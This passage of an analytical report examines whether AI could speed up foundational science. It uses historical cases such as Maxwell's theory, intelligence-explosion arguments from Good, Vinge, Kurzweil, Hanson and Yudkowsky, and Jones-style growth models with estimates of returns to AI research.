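# Can AI Speed Up Foundational Science Beyond the Pace Humans Have Set?

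## The question and its terms

Scientists in nearly every field have used artificial intelligence (AI) models for well over a decade, and that use has grown almost exponentially, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). A more recent idea is that AI could change the speed of science. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine to fit into 5 to 10. Such forecasts draw on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) begins with the same argument. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Scientific progress might then compound faster than human brains, training and institutions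 can change.

Sceptics mostly accept that AI helps researchers. Their objections are that ideas get harder to find as a field matures, that experiments take time whoever plans them, and that science already turns out far more papers than it used to without an obvious rise in breakthroughs. The two camps often talk past each other, because "AI speeds up science" can mean any of three things:

1. AI raises research output: more papers, code, proofs or candidate molecules for the same number of researchers.
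2. AI brings foundational advances sooner, meaning results that change the basis of a field.
3. The speed-up feeds itself, so that faster research produces better research tools and these make research faster still.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, but that the range of topics under study shrinks, a point Requarth (2026) stresses in *AI won't fix a broken system*. More output can therefore go along with less exploration. A speed-up that feeds itself also may not reach the rest of science. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving AI algorithms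 while its other abilities lag behind. Physics and medicine might benefit little from it. Conversely, an AI system could produce a new theory of gravity that does not help improve the next AI system.

By late 2026, AI systems take some part in most research work done on a computer. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, observes that much of an AI researcher's day consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data, reading data and launching experiments, and that current systems can now handle tasks of that length. Ord also lists writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them step by step. In the natural sciences, according to Manyika's *Introductory Notes* (2026), AI models predict structures from data, stand in for computationally demanding simulations, search sets of candidates too large to check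 one by one, and propose designs and hypotheses; some steer laboratory robots. Manyika, who leads AI research teams, judges that most examples so far are of better prediction or greater scale and speed, and fewer are of new discovery or understanding. He thinks novel conjectures and theories may be the hardest part for current systems. He wrote this early in the year, and the balance may have changed since. People still direct the work. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports shorter design cycles at the AI companies, with humans "still in the loop".

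### Foundational advances

A foundational advance is a result that changes what a field takes as its basic concepts, laws or methods, and so opens questions that nobody could ask before. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism is a clear case. By the middle of the nineteenth century physicists had a patchwork of separate laws for electricity and magnetism. In a paper of 1865 Maxwell derived the known effects from one set of equations and changed the picture behind them. Electric and magnetic forces no longer jumped between distant bodies; they acted through a field that filled the space in between. (Maxwell wrote twenty equations in twenty variables. The handful that students learn today is a later condensation, for which Oliver Heaviside and Heinrich Hertz usually get the credit.)

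Maxwell's equations implied that waves could travel through the electromagnetic field, and he could calculate their speed. He used the ratio between two systems of electrical units, which Weber and Kohlrausch had measured in the laboratory, and got 310,740,000 metres per second. This was about four percent higher than Foucault's measurement of the speed of light, 298,000,000 metres per second. Malcolm Longair gives these figures in his commentary *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*. Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. Physicists could then ask what other electromagnetic waves might exist at frequencies the eye cannot see, and that question led to radio. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, argues that a system trained on the electromagnetic measurements of the day might have predicted them perfectly and still never have found radio. This is only a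 thought experiment, but it shows the difference between predicting well and having a new concept.

The gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of the attraction between any two masses. Physicists have been trying to measure it for more than 225 years, according to NIST, the US government's measurement institute. In 2026 Stephan Schlamminger of NIST and his colleagues published a new value after about ten years of work, having rebuilt a French experiment from the early 2000s as closely as they could. Their value is 0.0235 percent lower than the French one (Science News, *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*). This is difficult and careful physics, but it did not change the law of gravity. Revising constants is routine, and the international CODATA task group has issued an adjusted set every four years since 1998 (*CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical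 Constants*, 2024).

So a result can be both difficult and useful without being foundational. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind describes "root node" bottlenecks, hard problems that much other work depends on. Solving one resembles a foundational advance but is not always one, because scientists may solve it while keeping all their existing concepts.

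The line is sometimes clear only decades later, because the definition depends on what a result makes possible. Maxwell, for example, mentioned his theory of electromagnetism only in passing in a presidential lecture in 1870, as "Another theory of electricity which I prefer". George Stokes, a leading British physicist, proved that it could not work as a theory of an elastic medium, which was the kind of theory many of his colleagues wanted. According to *Stochastic electromagnetic field propagation*, its acceptance remained doubtful until Heaviside reshaped the subject. Hertz produced electromagnetic waves ten years after Maxwell's death and almost 30 years after Maxwell had first identified light with them. Someone listing the great advances of the 1860s in 1875 could reasonably have left out Maxwell's theory.

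Similarly, Einstein's theory of special relativity at first explained the known data about as well as Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory, which kept the invisible medium that light was supposed to travel through. Djajadikerta argues that Einstein's theory stood out because so much followed from it, including the equivalence of mass and energy.

Even the measurement of G could turn out to be foundational. A dozen precision experiments over the past 50 years disagree with one another by more than they should. The likely reason is some disturbance that the experimenters have missed (Schlamminger's team found that air pressure had been one). But if the disagreement reflects a real feature of nature, the physicist Michael Ross told Science News, it would completely break physics. The measurements would then look in hindsight like the start of a foundational advance. Some of the results AI has helped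 to find in the past two or three years may also prove foundational, but nobody can yet say which.

### The human-driven pace

Saying that AI takes science beyond the pace humans have set requires a measure of that pace, and there are at least three candidates.

The number of breakthroughs per decade is the closest measure of what the question is about. But someone has to decide what counts as a breakthrough, and the case of Maxwell suggests that the count is least reliable for the most recent decades, which are the ones that matter for judging AI.

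Economists more often use total factor productivity, the part of economic output that measured labour and capital do not explain, as a proxy for technology. Official data on it cover long periods, and it does not require a panel to judge discoveries. But it lags far behind discovery and leaves out knowledge that never reaches a market. Maxwell's prediction of electromagnetic waves, for example, could not earn money until someone could produce the waves.

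One can also count the years from problem to solution. In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence of a protein's building blocks fully determines its shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence then took about fifty years, until the AI system AlphaFold. This measure is concrete, and AI should do well on it, but it covers only problems that people already know how to state. A foundational advance is often the discovery of a question that nobody had stated.

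These measures can easily give different results, so a claim that AI has exceeded the human pace means little unless it specifies the measure. Suppose that in the next five years AI systems solve hundreds of old problems in mathematics and structural biology using only familiar concepts. The time from problem to solution would fall sharply, but the number of foundational advances per decade would not change. Total factor productivity might not change either, if companies found no use for the answers. Or suppose that an AI system produces something on the scale of Maxwell's theory in 2027. Historians would eventually credit it to the 2020s, but it might not affect productivity figures before the 2050s.

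Another complication is that the human pace has never been set by a fixed number of people. *How AI could slow scientific progress*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, notes that the number of published papers doubles every 12 years and that seven large countries together quadrupled their investment in research and development between 2000 and 2021. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the research effort that produces it. If the rate had held steady while investment quadrupled, research productivity would have fallen by three quarters. Whether it has fallen, and by how much, has to be measured, but if it is falling, AI could help each researcher a great deal and still only keep science at its old speed.

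### One-off speed-up and self-sustaining acceleration

If AI raises the pace of foundational science, it may do so only once, by some factor, after which progress continues at the new speed. This report calls that a one-off speed-up. Or the pace may keep rising because of a feedback loop, in which the output of research becomes an input to later research. Acceleration is self-sustaining if this loop alone keeps raising the growth rate while outside inputs, such as people and chips, stay fixed.

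Two imaginary fields both start at one unit of progress a year, where one unit is a doubling of what the field can do. In the first, a new tool triples the pace, which then stays constant. In the second, each round of progress improves the tools a little.

| Year | One-off speed-up: doublings that year | Total so far | Self-sustaining acceleration: doublings that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
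| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 16 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 19 | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 22 | 4.5 | 19.2 |
| 9 | 3 | 25 | 5.4 | 24.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 28 | 6.4 | 31.0 |

In year four the accelerating field still moves at less than two thirds of the other's speed. It matches that speed in year six, but its total progress does not overtake the other's until year ten. So one cannot tell from the size of a speed-up which kind it is. The early figures in the accelerating column are ambiguous too, because a pace that rises from 1 to 1.9 over four years could equally come from an ordinary tool that spreads slowly from laboratory to laboratory and stops raising the pace once they all have it.

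The condition about outside inputs matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI capabilities rise faster while companies are also buying far more chips and hiring far more people, those extra inputs may explain the whole rise. A feedback loop alone shows little, since most technologies have one. Engineers, for example, design each generation of computers on the previous one. Ord likewise counts some cases as recursive self-improvement where AI only multiplies the speed of progress, and others where the gains quickly fade.

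Whether a loop fizzles or accelerates depends on its strength, which economists express as an elasticity. This is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. If one percent more researchers yield half a percent more results, the elasticity of results with respect to researchers is 0.5. For a feedback loop the input is the level a technology has already reached, call it *A*, and the output is the improvement researchers add to it each year. The growth rate is that yearly improvement divided by *A*. Suppose that *A* doubles, with people and chips unchanged:

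- With an elasticity of 0.5, the yearly improvement rises by a factor of about 1.4. It now has to be set against a level twice as high, so the growth rate drops to about 0.7 of what it was. Progress continues, ever more slowly in percentage terms.
- With an elasticity of exactly 1, the yearly improvement doubles too, and growth stays exponential at the old rate.
- With an elasticity of 1.5, the yearly improvement rises by a factor of about 2.8, and the growth rate is now 1.4 times what it was. The next doubling comes sooner than the last.

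Acceleration therefore becomes self-sustaining when the elasticity exceeds one. Cunningham and colleagues report that in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below one, and steady growth has required ever more research effort. It is still unknown whether AI, by doing research itself, adds enough to the loop to raise the total elasticity above one.

An elasticity can change, however. When it falls, the usual cause is a weak link, a necessary step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Suppose a project takes ten months, three for reading, coding and analysis and seven for an experiment that nobody can hurry. If AI does the three months' work ten times faster, the project takes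 7.3 months, which is about 1.4 times faster overall. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take seven months.

A weak link can also end a real acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of AI development than with others, and they expect "growth spurts" as a result. Faster progress on the parts where AI helps speeds up development overall, until the parts it cannot help with become the main constraint. The spurt then stalls, unless AI starts to speed up those parts too.

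## The argument that faster research tools speed up their own improvement

I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

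The machine could by definition design better machines, but the definition doesn't guarantee an explosion. Each machine might design a slightly better one, with every improvement smaller than the last, until progress levels off. The claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow doesn't address the size of the improvements, which is the subject of most of the later dispute.

Good also thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which was wrong. Some of his other guesses have held up better. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he says that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people have more imagination. Manyika made a similar judgement in 2026, that novel conjectures may be the hardest part of science for AI.

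### What later writers added

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that once minds smarter than ours drive progress, they will create still smarter minds, with each round taking less time than the last. He compared this with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such mental trials at much higher speeds to be an equally large step.

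But he did not think speed was enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever reach a human insight. The same doubt applies to foundational advances, since a fast researcher who never questions a field's concepts would only work through the existing ones sooner.

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complicated design work. Instead, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. This removes one reason to doubt Vinge, but steady hardware progress is not itself an intelligence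 explosion.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the argument to technology in general. People use the tools of one stage to build the tools of the next, and a technology that works well attracts more money, which speeds it up further. When one method reaches its limits, another takes over. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the world would see a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, in 25 years. A fixed ten-year doubling time would give about 67 years' worth of progress in 25 years and a century's worth in almost 30, so his figure depends on his further assumption that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

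His best evidence for that assumption was the rise in computer speed per dollar. By his count, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. Genewein and colleagues give an average growth rate of 1.5 times a year over six decades, which means doubling about every 20 months. The two series may not measure quite the same thing, but the more recent one looks like ordinary exponential growth rather than growth that keeps getting faster.

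In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies self-improving AI, narrowed the argument again. He counted only improvements that make a system better at making further improvements, and he thought that most technology, including most computer technology, falls well short of that standard.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) applied the argument to biology and medicine, forecasting 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, or roughly a tenfold speed-up. The forecast does not require an explosion, since a one-off speed-up would be enough. It does not require many foundational advances either, because new treatments could account for much of the gain. Amodei also discusses what might slow progress. MIT FutureTech quotes a bolder forecast from Sam Altman of OpenAI that is clearly about foundational science. His list of AI's coming triumphs includes "the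 discovery of all of physics". By September 2026 Amodei was describing the feedback loop as already under way, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

Researchers at Forethought, a non-profit, have explored the idea of a century of technological progress in a decade. Tom Davidson, a senior fellow there, suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the number of top human researchers behind the biggest AI innovations may be only in the "double digits". A company with AI systems as capable as these researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. Davidson's estimates include a thousandfold leap in AI capabilities within a year. Transformer also cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, suggesting that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast. These figures measure different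 things, but people who take this feedback loop seriously evidently disagree a great deal about its strength. Davidson regards limited computing power as the strongest objection to a rapid explosion.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Minds do research, with the help of tools. This is an observation, and nearly a definition.
2. Human minds change slowly. This is also an observation.
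3. Companies can copy AI researchers, run them faster than people work, and train new ones in months. All of this is already true of the software. That the copies amount to full researchers is partly an assumption.
4. The output of AI researchers includes better AI. This is partly observed, because people still direct the work.
5. The research workforce therefore grows with its own success, and research keeps getting faster. This is the conclusion, and nobody has yet observed it with people and chips held constant.

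The third premise has the most evidence, but that evidence is mixed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which one person effectively ran a team of nine AI research agents, setting some of the initial research directions while the agents did the research. This saved a lot of labour, but it is one experiment, from a company that sells the agents, and the human still chose at least part of what to study. Clark also reports that as AI takes on more of the work at Anthropic, people move to checking that work.

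For the fourth premise, Clark says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes most of the company's code. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already create or select training data for their successors. Both would count as AI helping to build AI, but the strong form of the premise, in which AI builds AI on its own, is still a forecast. Clark compares this strong form to a 3D printer that could print its own finer print head without any outside technology. He says no such class of technology has ever existed, but believes AI could reach this point within two years.

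The growth of the workforce is easier to quantify. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of AI algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply "effective compute", the combined effect of all three, by 10 billion. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, 10 billion could then run, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

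A good part of this number comes from outside the feedback loop. The factor of 2.5 reflects increased spending, which investors may not keep multiplying. Genewein and colleagues also give a more cautious estimate, in which the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year. Work that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Even this estimate relies partly on gains from outside the loop, since human researchers produced much of the past improvement in algorithms and chips. More advanced systems may also need much more computing power each, which would leave fewer copies.

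For the argument to apply to science as a whole, AI that gets better at AI research must also get better at physics or medicine, an additional premise that defenders of the argument often leave unstated. If the acceleration stays "narrow" in the sense of Cunningham and colleagues, all five steps could hold while the rest of science speeds up only a little.

### The pace of brains and the pace of models

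Much of the support for the second and third premises comes from a comparison of timescales. The evolutionary figures below are Kurzweil's rough ones. The last row comes from Clark, who went on parental leave in November 2025 and returned in late February 2026. By then, Anthropic had released a new model, Opus 4.6, and some of his colleagues no longer wrote any code themselves.

| Change | Approximate time |
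|---|---|
| First steps of life, such as primitive cells | Billions of years |
| Major shifts during the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups appeared | Tens of millions of years |
| Emergence of *Homo sapiens* | Hundreds of thousands of years |
| A child growing up | 18 years |
| Training a scientist, from first school year to doctorate | Over 20 years |
| A new AI model that changed how its makers work | Under 4 months |

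At that pace, AI companies could replace their models about 60 times while one scientist went from primary school to a doctorate. Each new model is also available to every user at once, whereas each new scientist has to learn the field from the beginning. Even if biologists learned how to improve the genes that shape the brain, they would have to wait about 18 years for the first improved researchers to grow up.

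However, the rows do not all describe the same kind of change. A new human generation replaces people without improving their brains, while a new AI model may be a large or small improvement. The interval between models is also weak evidence of a feedback loop. Anthropic used many human employees and a great many chips to release Opus 4.6, so a well-funded industry could be expected to release models a few months apart even without such a loop.

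### Human research sped up with the same brains

Science can speed up without faster brains. Human brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago, but research now moves far more quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) writes that in the early days of the species, tens of thousands of years could pass without much accumulation of technology, and that only in the last couple of hundred years could a person expect significant technological change within a lifetime.

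The changes were mostly outside the brain. Writing let people build on the work of others they had never met. Schools began to teach in a few years what had taken centuries to discover, and instruments let people observe things they could not have discovered by thinking alone. Even Maxwell needed a laboratory measurement to calculate the speed of electromagnetic waves.

Vinge argued in 1993 that every improvement in people's access to information, or in their ability to communicate it, is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test. On this view, the unit that does research is a person plus tools, and it has been changing quickly for centuries.

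This weakens the second premise, because the slowness of human brains evidently does not set the pace by itself. It also makes a feedback loop through tools more believable, since one has clearly operated for a long time. But that loop included population growth, as more technology led to more people, some of whom invented more technology. Bostrom describes technology, broadly defined to include methods and institutions, as the fundamental cause of long-term economic growth, which in turn allowed the world's population to pass six billion. The historical acceleration therefore does not prove that tools can keep speeding up research without population growth. AI would have to do the work that the additional people did.

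### Noah Smith's version

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks AI will speed up science. *A golden age of science is coming* (Smith, 2026) begins with the limited supply of scientists. More people can go to graduate school, but the most able tend to enter the hardest fields first, so average ability falls as research expands. Smith cites a 2024 estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this effect has lowered the average ability of researchers in the United States by 37 to 53 percent. Low birth rates make the shortage worse. If an AI agent can work as an autonomous researcher, Smith argues, the limit disappears, because companies can add researchers by building more chips and data centres. Adding copies of a model also doesn't lower average ability, because each copy is as able as the first, though they may all miss the same things.

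Smith's second claim is that AI can ease the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a researcher has to learn before reaching the edge of a field. AI can take in an entire literature quickly and show scientists where the edge is. It can also combine methods from distant fields, and Smith thinks much past innovation came from such combinations.

He also expects AI to remove the theory bottleneck, or at least to cut the time between an experiment and its explanation by a factor of ten. But by his own account the theory part of the cycle is typically short, so the saving would usually be small. Watson and Crick worked out the shape of DNA about a year after the necessary data existed, and a tenfold speed-up would have saved them about eleven months. Max Planck needed a couple of years to explain the radiation of hot bodies with his quantum hypothesis, and the same speed-up would have saved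 most of that time. Modern quantum theory, the closest of these examples to a foundational advance, took decades longer, according to Smith. If those decades went into new concepts and new experiments as well as mathematics, skill at mathematics would have shortened only part of them.

In Smith's feedback loop, scientific advances raise GDP, and a richer economy can pay for more electronic scientists. This loop is likely to be slower than one in which AI improves its own software, because a discovery has to become a product and earn money before it pays for any chips. It is also harder to dismiss, since societies have long used economic growth to fund more research.

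Smith calls the recent AI-assisted results very minor, preliminary efforts and does not claim that the golden age has arrived. He says it is far too early to tell how much AI will raise the growth of total factor productivity. He notes signs that AI is improving more slowly at open-ended conceptual research than at other things, so people may remain necessary for some long-term conceptual thinking. He would bet against this lasting much longer, but allows that it could. He also accepts that AI may eventually run into diminishing returns. His essay makes a good case that AI will increase the amount of research, but the case for faster foundational advances depends heavily on the conceptual work he is least sure about.

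### Hanson's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

Hanson objected in 2008 that innovation does not usually work the way Good imagined. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects his exchange with Yudkowsky. ("Foom", the sound of something bursting into flame, stands for a sudden take-off.) Hanson expected an AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each improvement gives others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. If progress consists of many small improvements scattered across an economy, a single system that rewrites its own design can supply only a few of them.

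In the comments under one of Yudkowsky's posts, Hanson wrote that many important innovations have opened up new things for people to improve, yet changes in the growth rate have been very rare. He asked why only changes to the architecture of a mind should count as "recursive".

Yudkowsky answered that earlier innovations had not changed the human brain, which produced them all. An AI that redesigned its own thinking would then use that improved thinking to make further improvements. *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains the difference using the computer mouse. A computer might give its users a 10 percent advantage on various problems, including building computers, but a mouse does not design better mice, and people still have to do most of the work. The effect would be different if every click raised the inventor's IQ by a point.

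Hanson found 10 percent an absurdly low estimate of how much modern computer tools improve an office worker's productivity. Yudkowsky replied that the "reinvestable" part is what matters, meaning the improvement that goes back into making better tools. A faster office worker mostly produces more office work rather than better tools.

Yudkowsky's distinction is useful for thinking about AI in science. An AI system that finds a new antibiotic may be immensely valuable while doing little to improve AI itself. Finding a better way to train AI models strengthens the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, though it may be of no direct use to patients.

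The evidence since 2008 on how AI improves favours Hanson. Genewein and colleagues report that gains in algorithmic efficiency come largely from many incremental changes, and only to a small extent from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But small, separate improvements are the kind of work a company could give to many AI agents. Hanson may have been right that innovation consists mostly of such improvements and still have underestimated how much of it one company could automate.

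### From self-improvement to explosion

Yudkowsky also gave an example of self-improvement that levels off. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own code. Suppose this lets the compiler do 20 percent more in the same time. It can then look for more optimizations, so a second round brings the total gain to 24 percent. A third brings it to 24.8 percent, and the total never passes 25 percent, because each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before. Yudkowsky uses *k* for the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement brings about. Here *k* < 1, and runaway improvement requires *k* > 1.

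One real case was EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It worked with rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion at a war game without ever having played a human, and Lenat also applied it to circuit design. But its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, and its progress stalled even though Lenat helped it discard bad rules. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. One of his readers argued similarly that better text editors help programmers write better editors, but not by much, because a significantly better editor requires better concepts, and nobody knew how to automate those.

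Yudkowsky nevertheless thought steady, human-scale progress extremely unlikely. According to the summary in a LessWrong rerun of his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or explode once someone turns it on itself. That claim is too strong without evidence about how quickly the next improvement gets harder to find. If the difficulty rises about as fast as the system's ability, progress could stay fairly steady for a long time. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes the returns to reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

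Genewein and colleagues also leave the outcome open. If each equal step in capability takes exponentially more effective compute, progress will be slow. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will grow exponentially. A strong enough feedback loop could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Mathematically, such growth reaches infinity in a finite time, a possibility Ray Solomonoff first discussed for AI in 1985. In natural systems, frictions usually slow the growth long before then, and the curve ends up S-shaped. Nobody knows when those frictions will set in for AI research.

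Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore holds only if each round of improvement raises the ability to make further improvements by more than the difficulty of finding the next one has grown.

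## Economic models of AI improving AI research

Economists had a way to compare the ability to make improvements with the difficulty of finding them long before anyone applied it to AI. The standard tool is a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, and several recent estimates of whether AI can speed up its own development start from it.

### Research effort and harder ideas

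In the Jones model a technology has a level, *A*. In AI research, *A* usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs only half as much computing power to reach the same ability. The improvement in a given year depends on research effort, *L*, and on the level already reached:

yearly improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The factor δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the yearly improvement by only about 41 percent. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. With the same researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β, which halves it if β is 1.

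Steady growth therefore requires a growing workforce. According to Ord, Jones suggested that technology had supplied this workforce by allowing the population to grow exponentially.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times *A* doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work so far) doubles once. This is exact when effort grows at a steady rate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that doubling a workforce overnight does not double the level of its technology, because that level depends on everything earlier researchers did.

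### AI as part of the effort

Once AI does the research, research effort, *L*, is no longer set outside the model. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *L* may more than double, because the new copies may also be more capable.

Let η be the feedback from technology to effort, meaning the percentage by which research effort rises when *A* rises by one percent. Effort is then proportional to A^η, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λη − β). It rises as *A* rises if λη is greater than β, or, put another way, if

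(λ/β) × η > 1

The returns to research multiplied by the feedback from technology to effort must exceed one. This is equivalent to requiring that the elasticity of the whole loop, 1 − β + λη, exceed one. The formula assumes that AI can do all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed.

This example assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling of *A* takes a year. If λ is 0.8 and η is 1.5, their product is 1.2. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies research effort by about 2.8 and the yearly improvement in *A* by about 2.3. Since *A* itself has only doubled, its growth rate is about 15 percent higher, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.7 and η is 1, the product is 0.7, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

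| Doubling | Product 1.2: years for this doubling | Total years | Product 0.7: years for this doubling | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 0.87 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 5th | 0.57 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| 10th | 0.29 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 30.3 |
| 20th | 0.07 | 7.2 | 52.0 | 272.6 |

With a product of 1.2, an unlimited number of doublings fits into about 7.7 years, whereas with 0.7 the tenth doubling alone takes about six and a half years. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes a little over ten months with 1.2 and a little under fifteen with 0.7, and the noise in real measurements of AI progress is much larger than that difference.

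The product determines whether progress accelerates, but the dates also depend on β, which sets how sharply it does. With a product of 1.2 and a β of 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and an unlimited number of doublings takes almost 15 years in total.

### Why no real process reaches infinity

In the model, *A* reaches infinity at 7.7 years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. One obstacle is that each doubling must happen faster than the last. In the example, the twentieth doubling takes 26 days and the fiftieth about ten hours. In those ten hours, the AI researchers would have to find an improvement, test it, build a better system and put it to work.

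Ord calls the time taken by one pass through the loop the generation time. He shows that progress can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite at every date. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar limit using a model that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In this model, once research is fast, the length of the development cycle limits further acceleration, and rising difficulty can later end that acceleration.

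According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, physical limits would also flatten the curve eventually, because returns drop below one as a technology nears them. That may not reassure people worried about the rapid growth before then. If efficiency in the example followed the model for ten doublings and then stopped improving, AI would still become about a thousand times more efficient in under six years.

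### Estimates of the returns

No company has fully automated its AI research, so nobody can directly observe whether progress would accelerate if AI did the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual indirect test, which compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. If algorithms have improved faster, the returns to research effort were probably above one, and progress should accelerate once better algorithms supply that effort themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies this test and finds that AI software is likely improving faster than research effort is growing.

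Published estimates differ by field. The estimates below come from a comparison by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, whose own model is discussed later.

| Field | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. In a 2025 note that they call rough, Davidson and colleagues use 1.2 for AI software as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reached this estimate by adjusting the efficiency data upwards, because better software also makes AI more capable, and downwards, to account for shortages of computing power. They estimate about a 50 percent chance that the software loop alone can sustain acceleration, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

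All these estimates come from a period when people did the research and their numbers at most doubled or tripled each year. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many AI researchers, they might duplicate one another's work far more. Limits on parallel work, which Epoch AI thinks could delay an explosion, would lower the returns just as AI began to take over the research, and this drop would not show up in the historical data.

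### A threshold for current models

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid some of these assumptions by drawing the research process as a graph. Each quantity is a point, with arrows to whatever it helps produce, and each arrow has an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of all the loops have to add up to more than one.

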